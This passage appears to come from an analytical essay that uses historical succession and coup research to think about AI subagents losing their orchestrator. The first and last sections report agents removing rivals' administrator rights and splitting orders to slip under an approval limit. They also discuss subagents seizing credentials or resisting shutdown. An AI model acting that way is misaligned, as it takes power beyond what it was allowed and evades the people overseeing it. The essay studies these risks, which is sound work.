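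Agents in the Hierarchical Game may be imitating human politicians, since they are asked for campaign speeches and a defence of the incumbent's record. Running the same game without the language of elections would show whether the deals persist. Borah made a similar change to SovSim, replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. GPT-4o-mini still destroyed the pool in all five games, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. At least in these two models, the word "king" did not cause the behaviour, though a model could still recognise a familiar human situation from the rules alone.

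The evidence that agents are disposed to seek power is much weaker. The unpaid deals come closest, but the agents making them had instructions to maximise their earnings. SovSim gave power to agents that had not sought it, and PowerBench measured whether models help others gain power, which is little evidence of whether they seek it for themselves.

A better test would give an agent a leading role that doesn't help with its task, then tell it to hand the role over while it still controls the passwords. If the agent resisted under many wordings of its instructions, neither a reward nor a political script would easily explain the resistance.

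## Why do human successions turn into power struggles?

In the election games, a manager that lost the vote became a worker again. Human rulers can fight to keep their posts, and their deputies can fight to take them, so political scientists have centuries of power struggles to study. Much of their work concerns two problems. Supporters may fight over the succession if they don't know who will come next, but a successor known in advance may not be willing to wait.

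### Why naming an heir is dangerous

Most autocrats share the proceeds of power with generals, ministers or nobles in return for loyalty. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) explains that when a ruler dies without an heir, most of these supporters would rather keep what they have than risk a fight, since the winner would probably get rid of the losers. But to avoid a fight they must all back the same person, and each has to guess whom the others will choose, which is known as the coordination problem. The five subagents in the database migration would have to make similar guesses if they had no rule for replacing the orchestrator.

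The problem affects a regime long before the ruler is gone. Rush writes in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the day of the crisis "casts a long shadow before". A supporter who expects a struggle has reason to prepare for it, or to seize power early and so become the obvious person for the others to follow.

A ruler can name a successor to solve the coordination problem and prevent a fight after the ruler's death. But the successor then has a motive to remove the ruler, because they will take the throne as soon as the ruler is gone. Supporters who want to be on good terms with the next ruler also start to gather around the successor, which makes it easier to overthrow the current one. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in *The Problem of Successorship in Dictatorial Regimes* (1952).

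Elizabeth I of England hesitated to name an heir for this reason. According to an article on OUPblog, she told the Scottish ambassador that the English "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that modern autocrats mostly avoid naming an heir too. One exception was Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led Kazakhstan for 29 years when he handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019. Nazarbayev kept control of the Security Council, but Tokayev forced him out of that role during mass protests in January 2022 and arrested several of his allies.

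*The Prince—or Better No Prince?* (Konrad and Mui, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which an appointed heir is an especially dangerous rival to the ruler but can also protect the ruler against other challengers.

### How fear can start a fight

The crown-prince problem can arise even when the heir isn't greedy. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) models a ruler and an heir who each fear that the other will strike first. The heir's fear is reasonable, since Zhou identifies 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost the title, and 21 of them were executed, either by the monarch who removed them or by the next one.

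In the model, the heir's power, *S*, is the probability that a rebellion would succeed. Taking the throne is worth *R* to the heir, and losing the title or a rebellion costs *b*. On average, a rebellion is therefore worth:

*S* × *R* − (1 − *S*) × *b*

If the ruler dies first, the heir takes the throne with probability *S* + *w*, where *w* is the help that law and custom give to a lawful heir.

Suppose *R* and *b* are both 10, *S* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.3. A rebellion is worth −2 and a peaceful succession 4, so an heir who feels safe will wait. But if the ruler removes the heir first, the heir loses 10. An heir who sees more than a 43% chance of removal will therefore rebel, even though the rebellion will probably fail. Stronger legal protection makes waiting more attractive, so raising *w* to 0.5 raises that threshold from 43% to 56%. These figures leave out changes over time, which Zhou's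 full model includes.

Zhou finds that conflict between a ruler and an heir is most likely in the middle of their relationship. At first the heir is too weak to be a threat, and near the end the dying ruler has little reason to look for another heir.

In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock proposed primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, as a solution. Supporters know whom to follow, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the ruler, so he can wait and still expect a long reign. A brother of about the ruler's age might die before his turn came.

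### Eight centuries of monarchs

Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with elective monarchy, in which the leading nobles chose a ruler, usually from the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother before any of his sons. Agnatic seniority was common in Slavic states such as early Poland and Kiev.

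| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed by domestic opponents | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

The percentages understate the difference, because monarchs under primogeniture reigned longer, so their opponents had more time to depose them. For every 100 years of rule, opponents deposed about 0.7 monarchs under primogeniture, 4.0 under election and 6.3 under agnatic seniority.

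To allow for the length of reigns, the researchers used Cox survival models, which estimate the risk of deposition at each point in a reign among the monarchs still on the throne. A monarch who died naturally after ten years counts as not deposed for those ten years and then drops out. When the researchers controlled only for general trends over time, the risk was 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. It was 63% lower when they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

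They then compared each state only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of permanent features such as geography. The risk was 66% lower in periods of primogeniture than in periods of election. This is the most convincing result, although it depends on the 12 states that changed their succession rule.

The evidence for the age gap as the explanation is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons. This fits Tullock's argument, but the data include only the person who took the throne, not everyone who had been waiting for it. A usurper is more likely to be an ambitious brother than a young son, so the deposition itself could explain why the successor was a brother and why the age gap was small. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem. Birth dates for all the possible heirs would have allowed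 a better test, but they could not collect them.

The definition of a deposition also affects the numbers. The researchers counted as deposed any monarch who was murdered by domestic enemies or died in a civil war. The historian John Morby's narrower list, which leaves out most of these deaths, gives the same order, with 8% for primogeniture, 21% for election and 43% for agnatic seniority.

A more serious concern is that the researchers counted a succession law only if it had worked at least once, with the new monarch surviving the first year, so a primogeniture law that failed its first test would not count against primogeniture. They got similar results when they used long periods of primogeniture in practice instead of the law, but a practice also has to be fairly stable to last long.

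Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a king who already controlled the nobles would find it easier to adopt primogeniture. The comparison within states reduces this concern but can't remove it, because a monarchy may grow stronger and change its law at the same time. Primogeniture probably did make rulers safer, since the effect is large under both definitions, but the 66% is best read as a rough figure.

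The researchers found the same pattern among 44 rulers of nine modern absolute monarchies, mostly in the Gulf. Members of the ruling elite deposed none of the 11 rulers under primogeniture and 11 of the 33 under other arrangements. Because there were no depositions under primogeniture, the researchers could not analyse the difference statistically.

### A clear rule that failed

Monarchs under agnatic seniority were the least secure, even though the rule normally identifies a single heir, just as primogeniture does, and so should solve the coordination problem equally well. The heir was often nearly as old as the ruler, which gave him reason to be impatient, and the other brothers in line behind him had the same reason. States seem to have accepted this because the rule almost always supplied an adult who could lead an army.

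Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that the crown-prince problem was more dangerous than the coordination problem, and that a ruler was better off with no clear heir than with one of about the same age. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for primogeniture. They found that the risk of deposition, by their own definition, was 38% higher under agnatic seniority than under election after controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, but that difference could be due to chance. In their comparison within states, the risk was 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority as under election.

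In Zhou's model, a clear rule can fail for another reason. A ruler who can choose when to name an heir will do it while the candidate is still weak. A fixed order of succession takes away that choice, so a brother may already be powerful when he becomes next in line.

### Succession by contest

The Ottoman Empire long had no rule for choosing among a sultan's sons. According to Ricottone's notes on Tullock's *Autocracy*, a prince went to a remote province at 12 to gain experience. When the sultan died, the princes raced to Istanbul. The first to arrive took the throne, and most of the others were usually killed so that they could not become rivals.

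This simplified account shows how the arrangement dealt with the two problems. A reigning sultan had less to fear from his sons, because none was sure to inherit and all were far from the capital. The danger came at his death, when each prince had to win or risk being killed. The philosopher Montesquieu argued that contenders have more reason for ambition when they expect prison or death if they lose. In the seventeenth century, the dynasty began confining possible heirs to the palace, which kept them from building support but also from learning to govern.

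*Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) suggests that other dynasties tolerated violent contests because a contest was more likely than birth order to select a good commander. Where cavalry armies from Inner Asia dominated warfare, a realm's survival depended heavily on its ruler's skill in command. But in data on more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia, rulers without father-to-son succession reigned for only about six years on average, compared with just over 15 for those with it, partly because sons come to the throne younger.

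Primogeniture had a similar drawback in European monarchies. It regularly put children on the throne, as in England in 1216, when Henry III became king at nine. His regent had to fight a civil war and hold off a French prince who wanted the crown. Kokkonen and Sundell found that in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, perhaps because more of those monarchs were inexperienced.

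In later centuries, the pattern reversed. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout the period, ten still existed in 1800, and foreign enemies had conquered only one. All 11 states that never used it had lost their independence, nine of them by conquest. Many of these were in eastern and south-eastern Europe, so their location may explain part of the difference.

### Does a ruler's death cause the war that follows?

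It is hard to tell whether a change of ruler causes civil war, because a war can also cause a change of ruler, and a famine or an unpopular tax can cause both. The same two political scientists addressed this problem in a later study of 28 European states over 800 years, which Opalo presents in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*.

The researchers looked at monarchs who died naturally. Discontented nobles don't usually cause a king to die of a fever, so if civil wars break out more often after such deaths than at other times, the vacancy itself is the likely cause. They found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that wars of succession declined "drastically" when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

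The method is imperfect because nobles can see that an old king is failing and may start fighting before he dies. It also isolates only the effect of losing a king, not the effect of hereditary rules. States did not adopt those rules at random, and Europe changed in many other ways over those centuries. The study is therefore stronger evidence that vacancies cause wars than that primogeniture prevents them.

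A regime's total risk also depends on how often it changes its leader. In *The Changing of the Guard*, Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues studied a thousand years of European successions and two centuries of successions worldwide. Civil war over the succession was more likely overall in some fairly democratic systems than in some autocratic ones, mainly because democracies change leaders more often. For example, a country that changes its leader every four years, with a 1% risk of war each time, can expect 0.25 such wars in a century. A country that changes its leader every 25 years, with a 5% risk each time, can expect 0.2.

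### When modern autocrats die

Modern autocracies usually survive the death of their leader. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Coups took place in the same year as 6% of the deaths and 32% of the other departures.

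These figures are consistent with the finding about kings and civil wars, because the two studies used different comparisons. The European study compared the danger after a ruler's death with the danger when the ruler didn't change, while the modern one compared it with the danger after a coup, a revolt or another kind of departure. A leader's death can therefore be riskier than an ordinary year and still be safer than a revolt.

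The modern comparison also favours natural deaths. People who revolt against a leader often want to bring down the whole regime, so unsurprisingly few regimes survive a revolt. The autocrats who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for the others, which suggests that many of their regimes were already stable.

A regime can also survive while its members fight over who will lead it. After Stalin died, the Soviet leadership forced out his successor, Georgy Malenkov, within about two years. Nikita Khrushchev then survived an attempt to remove him in 1957 and lost power in a palace coup in 1964. Stalin's death would still count as one that the regime survived, so the 87% can include deaths that were followed by power struggles.

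### Sudden and violent deaths

An assassination gives a regime little time to prepare. *The Political Consequences of Assassination* (Iqbal and Zorn, 2008) examined all assassinations of heads of state between 1952 and 1997 and found that they caused the most instability in countries where succession was informal and unregulated.

Those countries may already have been more fragile, because how a country handles succession also seems to affect who becomes a target. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015) identifies powerful autocrats without a regulated succession as the heads of state most at risk. Iqbal and Zorn's *Sic semper tyrannis?* (2006) also links succession arrangements to assassination risk, but finds that weak, repressive leaders in non-democratic systems face the most danger. Their findings conflict on whether a leader's power attracts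 or deters assassins.

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken accounted for fragile countries by comparing successful assassination attempts with failed ones between 1875 and 2004. Whether a bullet kills its target is mostly luck, so the countries in the two groups should otherwise be similar. An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy if the attempt succeeded than if it failed. Losing a leader can therefore change a regime by itself, even though most regimes survive a leader's natural death.

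### When a vacancy passes quietly

Agreement among the leader's supporters seems to matter more than following the written rule. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over when President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took power instead, and the political system remained intact. In their article for Good Authority, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the people around a dying autocrat have usually chosen to support the regime until then, and a quarrel would endanger their privileges. A coup or revolt, by contrast, is a sign that the agreement has already broken down.

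Such agreement is easier to reach through an established organisation, such as a ruling party, an army or a royal family. Among highly personal dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, 22% collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of the more institutionalised ones. Recent protests or coups also increased the risk of collapse. Even among the highly personal dictatorships, nearly four in five survived the leader's death, although the article on OUPblog states that many dictatorships do not outlive their first leader.

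In Iran, Israeli and American air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and the regime appointed his son Mojtaba a week later. In March, Vatanka observed in *Decapitation strikes unlikely to topple Iran's regime* (2026) that the system had not fractured and that the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces, had increased their control over it.

By early July, Iran's new leader had still not appeared in public. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, religious and civilian figures who had been making decisions since his father's death. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, report that he did not even send a written message to the main funeral ceremonies. Iran had filled the post within a week, but more than four months later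 it was still unclear how much power the new leader had.

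## What makes a coup likely, and do succession rules lower the risk?

A coup is an attempt by people inside the state to seize the leading position outside the rules. Kim and Sudduth report in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* that about a third of the leaders who leave office in dictatorships lose it this way. A coup is most likely when people close to power have little to gain by waiting and expect others to join them. Autocracies with succession rules tend to have fewer coups, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference the rules cause.

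### Strike or wait

A person who could lead a coup has to compare the value of striking now with the value of waiting. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, calculate the value of a coup in the same way as Zhou did for an heir's rebellion, but for anyone who might take part:

*P* × *b* − (1 − *P*) × *k*

Here *P* is the chance of success, *b* is what success is worth, and *k* is what failure costs.

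Suppose that ruling the country is worth 100 to a minister, a failed coup is worth −50, and a coup would succeed with a probability of 0.4. Striking is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10. If the minister has a 0.2 chance of succeeding the ruler peacefully, and values a later gain at 0.9 of an immediate one, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18, so the minister waits. If the chance of succession were only 0.05, waiting would be worth 4.5 and the minister would strike.

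Waiting is worth nothing to someone with no chance of succession, so a coup is worthwhile whenever *P* is above 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), which is one third in this case. The minister who values waiting at 18 would need a chance of success above 45%. People with good prospects of succession therefore pass up opportunities that an excluded rival would take.

When a ruler names a successor, every candidate's chance of succeeding changes at once. Suppose five ministers each have a 0.2 chance, and the ruler promises the post to one of them. That minister's chance rises to 0.8, and the other four drop to 0.05 each.

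| Minister | Chance of succession | Value of waiting | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five, before the choice | 0.20 | 18 | 10 |
| The named successor | 0.80 | 72 | 10 |
| Each of the other four | 0.05 | 4.5 | 10 |

All five preferred to wait before the successor's appointment, but four of them prefer to strike after it. The successor may, however, help to defend the ruler. If this lowers the others' chance of a successful coup from 0.4 to 0.35, striking is worth only 2.5 to them and they go back to waiting.

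The successor may also become more dangerous. If the new position raises the successor's chance of a successful coup to 0.6, striking is worth 40. A successor who feels secure still waits, because waiting is worth 72. A successor who sees an even chance that the ruler will dismiss them first values waiting at only 36, and strikes. Much of the disagreement about succession rules is about which of these changes is largest in practice.

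### Why people join the side they expect to win

A coup's chance of success, which the example treats as fixed, depends on how many soldiers and officials take part, and each of them wants to end up on the winning side. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

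Plotters can take advantage of this by bluffing. According to a review of the book in Australian Outlook, they try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to another review, in War on the Rocks, they use broadcasts to announce that they have already won, rather than to justify the coup. If enough officers believe this, they join, and the coup succeeds.

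A broadcast has an advantage over private messages because every officer who hears it knows the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out how much Singh's argument draws on Michael Chwe's work on the idea.

Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. He argues that generals have the connections and influence to control what other officers hear, while coups by junior officers are harder and more likely to end in bloodshed or civil war. Generals may also attempt a coup only when the odds are good, because they usually have more to lose than captains and better prospects if they stay loyal. That would raise their success rate even if they had no special influence over what others expect.

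Baker and colleagues model the coordination problem mathematically, measuring a regime's strength, θ, by the share of potential participants who must join for a coup to succeed. If θ is above 1, the regime survives even if everyone joins, and if it is zero or less, the regime is bound to fall. In between, the coup succeeds if everyone expects a large turnout and therefore joins, and fails if everyone expects a small one and stays home.

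To work out which of these happens, the researchers assume that each person sees the regime's strength with a small error. Someone who is just undecided can't tell how many of the others saw a slightly weaker regime and will join. When the errors are tiny, every turnout from nobody to everybody is equally likely from this person's point of view, so the chance that at least a share θ will join is 1 − θ. Joining breaks even when:

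(1 − θ) × *b* = θ × *k*

This gives θ = *b*/(*b* + *k*). If each participant gains 100 from success and loses 50 from failure, a coup succeeds against any regime that less than two thirds of them could overthrow, and fails against stronger ones. If the ruler raises that loss to 200, the limit falls to one third. Harsher punishment deters each participant directly and also makes each one expect fewer others to join.

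Real officers may not reason this way. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support, and others in which people's choices were more consistent with thinking just a few steps ahead.

### Why about half of all attempts succeed

Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, report that one common dataset lists 111 successful coups and 112 other attempts in Africa since 1950. They count eleven African coups between 2020 and 2025. Baker and colleagues report that attempts have become less frequent over the longer term, but the success rate has stayed fairly stable.

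Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate of coups reveals little about regimes because plotters wait to strike until their chances justify the risk. When a regime becomes stronger, such moments become rarer, but the plotters' chances at those moments stay the same, so the regime doesn't defeat a larger share of its challengers. In a simple model where plotters either strike or wait, those with nothing to gain by waiting would succeed half the time if the prize and the punishment were equally large.

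Capozza's argument is theoretical, and a stable success rate could have other causes. For example, attempts might have become rarer because power is worth less now, or because plotters have different information. Still, the argument is a good reason to judge succession rules by how many coups people attempt rather than how many fail.

Capozza also argues that staying neutral is risky. The winners of a coup purge the losers, so people who would prefer to stay out have a reason to act early. Plotters with a reputation for cruelty can benefit from this fear, but people will not join a junta that frightens them too much.

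### Insiders and outsiders

*Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman, 2023) tries to forecast successful coups in 103 autocracies between 1961 and 2006. It uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, with 23 facts about each country in each year. The model rates a randomly chosen year with a successful coup as riskier than a randomly chosen year without one 89% of the time.

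The leader's age, the size of the economy, the population and the presence of a ruling party improved the forecasts most. Demonstrations, riots, strikes and terrorism were among the least useful predictors. This fits Capozza's view that weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power decide a coup, and that a large crowd cannot replace them.

People inside the state can still want different things. Kim and Sudduth distinguish between reshuffling coups, which replace the leader with another member of the same ruling group, and regime-change coups, which replace the whole group. Argentina's junta went through reshuffling coups in the early 1970s. The officers who overthrew the monarchies of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969 carried out regime-change coups. Of the 310 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, 117 were reshuffling and 193 were regime-change.

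The researchers then looked at 118 countries to see whether political parties and legislatures made either kind of coup less likely. They controlled for income, economic growth, population, the end of the Cold War, the time since the last coup and whether the leader came from the military. A party that supported the regime was associated with a fall in the yearly probability of a reshuffling attempt from 3.9% to 1.9%. Legislatures were associated with a similar fall. They found no clear effect of either institution on regime-change coups, so they conclude that institutions deter only reshuffling coups, which account for less than 38% of attempts.

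Their explanation resembles the choice between striking and waiting. Members of the ruling group mostly want to keep the leader in check, and regular meetings of a party committee let them do this without violence. Consistent with this, reshuffling coups were especially rare where the party's executive committee could make policy independently of the leader. Among otherwise similar cases, the odds of an attempt were about 76% lower with such a party. Junior officers or members of an excluded ethnic group can't reach the leadership through a committee that others control, so it gives them no reason to wait.

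The evidence that parties and legislatures do nothing to prevent regime-change coups is weaker. Kim and Sudduth counted an effect as meaningful only if it lowered the yearly probability of such a coup by at least 3.4 percentage points. The average probability was 4.2%, so a party that halved the risk would not have met this standard. The safer conclusion is that these institutions deter insiders more than outsiders.

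The same reasoning probably applies to succession rules, though Kim and Sudduth did not study them. A line of succession gives people a reason to wait only if they have a place in it, or expect to get one.

### How a successor might protect a ruler

Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators faced fewer coup attempts when their regimes had institutionalised succession rules. They argue that the rules give some members of the elite "more to gain with patience than with plotting", which leaves plotters with fewer people to recruit. According to Lee (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, they also argue that plotters find it harder to trust each other because someone who betrays a plot can move up the line of succession.

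Frantz and Stein knew that coup risk might affect whether a country has succession rules. One of their methods, instrumental variables, addresses this by using only the differences in rules that come from some outside factor. The method works if that factor affects coups only through the rules, but the data can't fully confirm this.

The political scientist Anne Meng studied 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2010. Wescott (2021), reviewing Meng's book *Constraining Dictatorship*, reports that regimes that combined constitutional succession rules with informal power-sharing had fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to change leaders peacefully. This finding does not isolate the effect of the succession rules from that of power-sharing. Term limits mattered much less, since they set a date for the leader to go without naming a replacement.

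The choice of successor may matter too. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) finds that African autocracies were more likely to have peaceful transitions if they formally named the vice president as successor. Vice presidents have access to money and other resources, which discourages rival factions from challenging them. Meng argues that naming someone without a power base is ineffective.

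But a powerful successor also makes the crown-prince problem worse. Konrad and Mui use a model to weigh that danger against the protection an heir can give. The model has a king, a prince whom the king may appoint as successor, and a duke who also wants the throne. If the duke rebels, the prince sides with the king, so the duke must defeat both. Konrad and Mui call this the barrier effect. The king benefits from appointing a prince when this effect outweighs the added threat from the prince.

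The result depends on the prince staying loyal against the duke. Lee objects that the two can never work together in the model, although an ambitious successor and a resentful general might well do so. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, see a similar dilemma whenever a ruler shares power. A rival with real power can hold the ruler to a bargain, which makes the bargain more believable, but can also use that power to take over. They conclude that the overall effect of sharing power on the ruler's survival is ambiguous.

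### The people who are not chosen

Lee's undergraduate thesis presents a model in which the successor can turn against the ruler, and the other members of the elite can strike before the successor becomes too strong. In this model, naming a successor usually makes the ruler less safe. It helps only in a narrow range of cases, mainly when the person chosen was already a serious threat and the promise of succession persuades them to wait.

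Lee also points out that autocracies had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023. By comparison, Sudduth reports in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* that autocracies had a ruling party about 73% of the time and a legislature about 78% of the time between 1946 and 2010. If naming a successor made most rulers safer, we would expect more of them to do it. This evidence is only suggestive, because rulers can be wrong about what keeps them safe.

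Zimbabwe is an example of what can happen when someone loses their place in the line of succession. Sharman describes how Robert Mugabe set possible successors against each other for years, so that none became strong enough to challenge him. In 2017, he dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his wife, Grace Mugabe. Mnangagwa no longer had much to gain by waiting. With the army's support, he overthrew Mugabe shortly afterwards.

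Mexican presidents handled the same problem more successfully. Between 1934 and 2000, power changed hands peacefully 11 times, once every six years. Each president chose his successor from the cabinet but made it look as if three or four ministers were still in the running. He announced his choice as late as possible, and the ruling party united behind it before the losers could act. In the earlier illustration, three or four ministers with equal chances would each value waiting at 22 to 30, well above the 10 they could expect from striking. The ministers also knew when the president's term would end, whereas a prince may have to wait decades for a king to die.

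As in the Ottoman Empire, this uncertainty protected the ruler only while he was alive. If a Mexican president had died before choosing a successor, the party would have had no agreed candidate.

### Do secure rulers name successors?

Sharman argues that cause and effect may run the other way, a concern that also applied to primogeniture. A ruler who controls the army can safely name a successor, while a threatened ruler may be afraid to, so regimes with successors could have fewer coups even if the successors did nothing to prevent them. Mugabe, for example, created the vice presidency in 1987, when he had just absorbed the main opposition party and was at the height of his power.

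To test this, Sharman used his coup forecasts to compare each country with itself at times of higher and lower risk. When the risk of a coup rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points. That is a substantial change, since autocracies had a vice president in only about 20% of the years he examined.

But one of his own examples suggests a different explanation. In El Salvador, the forecast risk rose from about 20% in 1979 to 45% in 1980, and the country had no vice president for nearly all of 1980 because a junta had seized power in October 1979 and suspended the office. If new juntas often do this, vice presidents will be missing in high-risk years because of the previous coup, whether or not rulers consider their own safety when they name a successor.

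Sharman argues against the view that vice presidents prevent coups, but he would also find fewer vice presidents in risky years if that view were true. He reduces this problem by leaving the vice presidency out of the forecast data. He can't remove it entirely, because some of the data, such as economic growth, may itself depend on how stable the regime is.

Meng expects selection to work the other way. Sharman quotes her argument that a secure leader "has no reason to create succession policies", and that leaders in danger are the ones who need them. If she is right, regimes with succession rules were at greater risk from the start, and a simple comparison would make the rules look less effective than they are. Wescott's review offers some support for this, since it reports that African leaders usually adopted such rules within their first year in office, before most could have become very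 secure.

Succession rules probably lower the risk of a coup in some regimes, but the existing studies can't establish by how much. Sharman's sample covers much more of the world than Meng's, and he estimates coup risk directly, while Meng had to infer a leader's strength from facts such as whether the leader had founded the state or come to power in a coup. But the El Salvador case shows that Sharman's method can misclassify the effects of a coup as a ruler's choice.

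The disagreement is mainly about rulers who are still in office. Sharman himself argues in a later paper, *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (2024), that succession rules make a coup less likely if the ruler's post becomes vacant. A vacancy is the more relevant case for the five subagents in the database migration, because their orchestrator has already stopped responding.

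## How far does the comparison between ruling elites and subagents hold?

The comparison holds best for the problem of agreeing on a leader, and worst for the rivals' motives. A dead ruler's supporters may fight because the throne is valuable, they fear whoever wins it, and some of them control soldiers. They also don't know whom the others will obey, and nobody above them can decide. Subagents that lose their orchestrator don't know whom the others will obey either. Whether they meet the other conditions depends largely on the instructions and permissions people gave them.

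### What would a subagent gain by taking over?

A general who seizes power may enjoy it for years, but Subagent A would get no such reward. In the election games, the manager had a salary only because the researchers wrote one into the rules. Control can still help an agent finish its work, so A could seek it without wanting power for its own sake. If A has instructions to move every account before the office opens, and B's repairs keep delaying it, A gets closer to its goal by ordering B to stop.

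Conflicting instructions can therefore cause a power struggle between subagents even when neither is ambitious. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer, where one agent has to keep products in stock and another has to limit the money spent on unsold goods. Neither gains anything for itself. The stock agent orders more, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, the cash agent demands the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

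Subagents probably fear the winner less than ruling elites do. An Ottoman prince who lost the race to Istanbul usually died, but if B loses, the company can restart it or replace it with a copy. B may have no stake in its own survival, though it might still resist a shutdown because it couldn't finish its task.

But an agent with nothing to lose is also harder to deter. In the strike-or-wait example, a minister with no hope of succession needed a chance of success above one third. If the penalty for failure were 1 instead of 50, a chance of about 1% would be enough. An agent whose work ends with the migration also has less reason to wait, because it can't hope to rule later as a minister might. Anthropic observes that agents have "no reputation to lose", and Reid and colleagues that nobody can hold them accountable as one would an employee. Training can partly replace punishment by making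 a model less inclined to take unauthorised actions, though the backend experiment showed how much this inclination varies between models.

### Credentials in place of soldiers

Subagents can use credentials against rivals the way ruling elites use force. In Anthropic's backend experiment, some agents locked rivals out by removing their administrator rights or blocking their remote log-ins.

Plotters in a coup have to persuade officers to join them, but an agent with administrator rights can take over a database alone, within seconds, even if every other agent objects. An agent that lacks the necessary permission can't do this even with the support of all the others. A permission check may contain mistakes, but it can't change sides as a palace guard can.

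Reid and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, much as companies set spending limits for their staff. In the migration, the orchestrator's own credentials are the main danger. If the orchestrator kept them in a file that all five subagents can read, any subagent could start using them at 2:20 a.m.

### A principal who may be asleep

When a king died, often nobody above the nobles could choose his successor. Subagents, by contrast, have a principal who can appoint a new orchestrator, restart the old one or cancel the task. An agent that seizes control therefore keeps it only until the principal steps in.

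This helps only if the subagents can reach the principal. If the staff arrive at 7 a.m., the five subagents will have spent almost five hours in roughly the same position as the nobles, which is longer than the four-hour episodes in the backend experiment.

### Why copies may all step forward, or all hold back

Subagents are often copies of one model and tend to make the same choices, whereas human rivals differ in temperament, so some try to take power while others hang back. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch (a separate line of changes to the code). This similarity may also have worsened the flood of 2.4 million job requests in the queue experiment. The evidence there is weaker, because any agent that needs a turn is tempted to ask more often, and a mix of models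 might have done the same.

Anthropic did not compare its agents with people, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city or a colour. When they were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they were rewarded for giving a different answer, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy made little difference.

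Choosing a leader can be either kind of task. If each subagent asks "Which of us should lead?", they all need to name the same agent, and copies should be good at that. If each asks "Should I take charge?", one has to answer yes and the other four no, so being alike makes the task harder.

In the extreme case, the second question has no answer. As *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts, Angluin proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous machines can't elect a leader if they follow fixed rules without randomness. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that if the machines run the same program from the same starting state, and their positions in the network are equivalent, they can keep making the same move at every step, so when one declares itself leader, the others do too. Giving each machine a different number solves the problem,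 because the machines can agree that the lowest number wins.

Randomness also helps, but only if the agents choose independently. Suppose each of the five subagents takes charge with a probability of one in five. If they choose independently, exactly one takes charge 41% of the time, nobody does 33% of the time, and two or more do 26% of the time. If they always make the same choice, nobody takes charge 80% of the time and all five do 20% of the time, so there is never exactly one leader.

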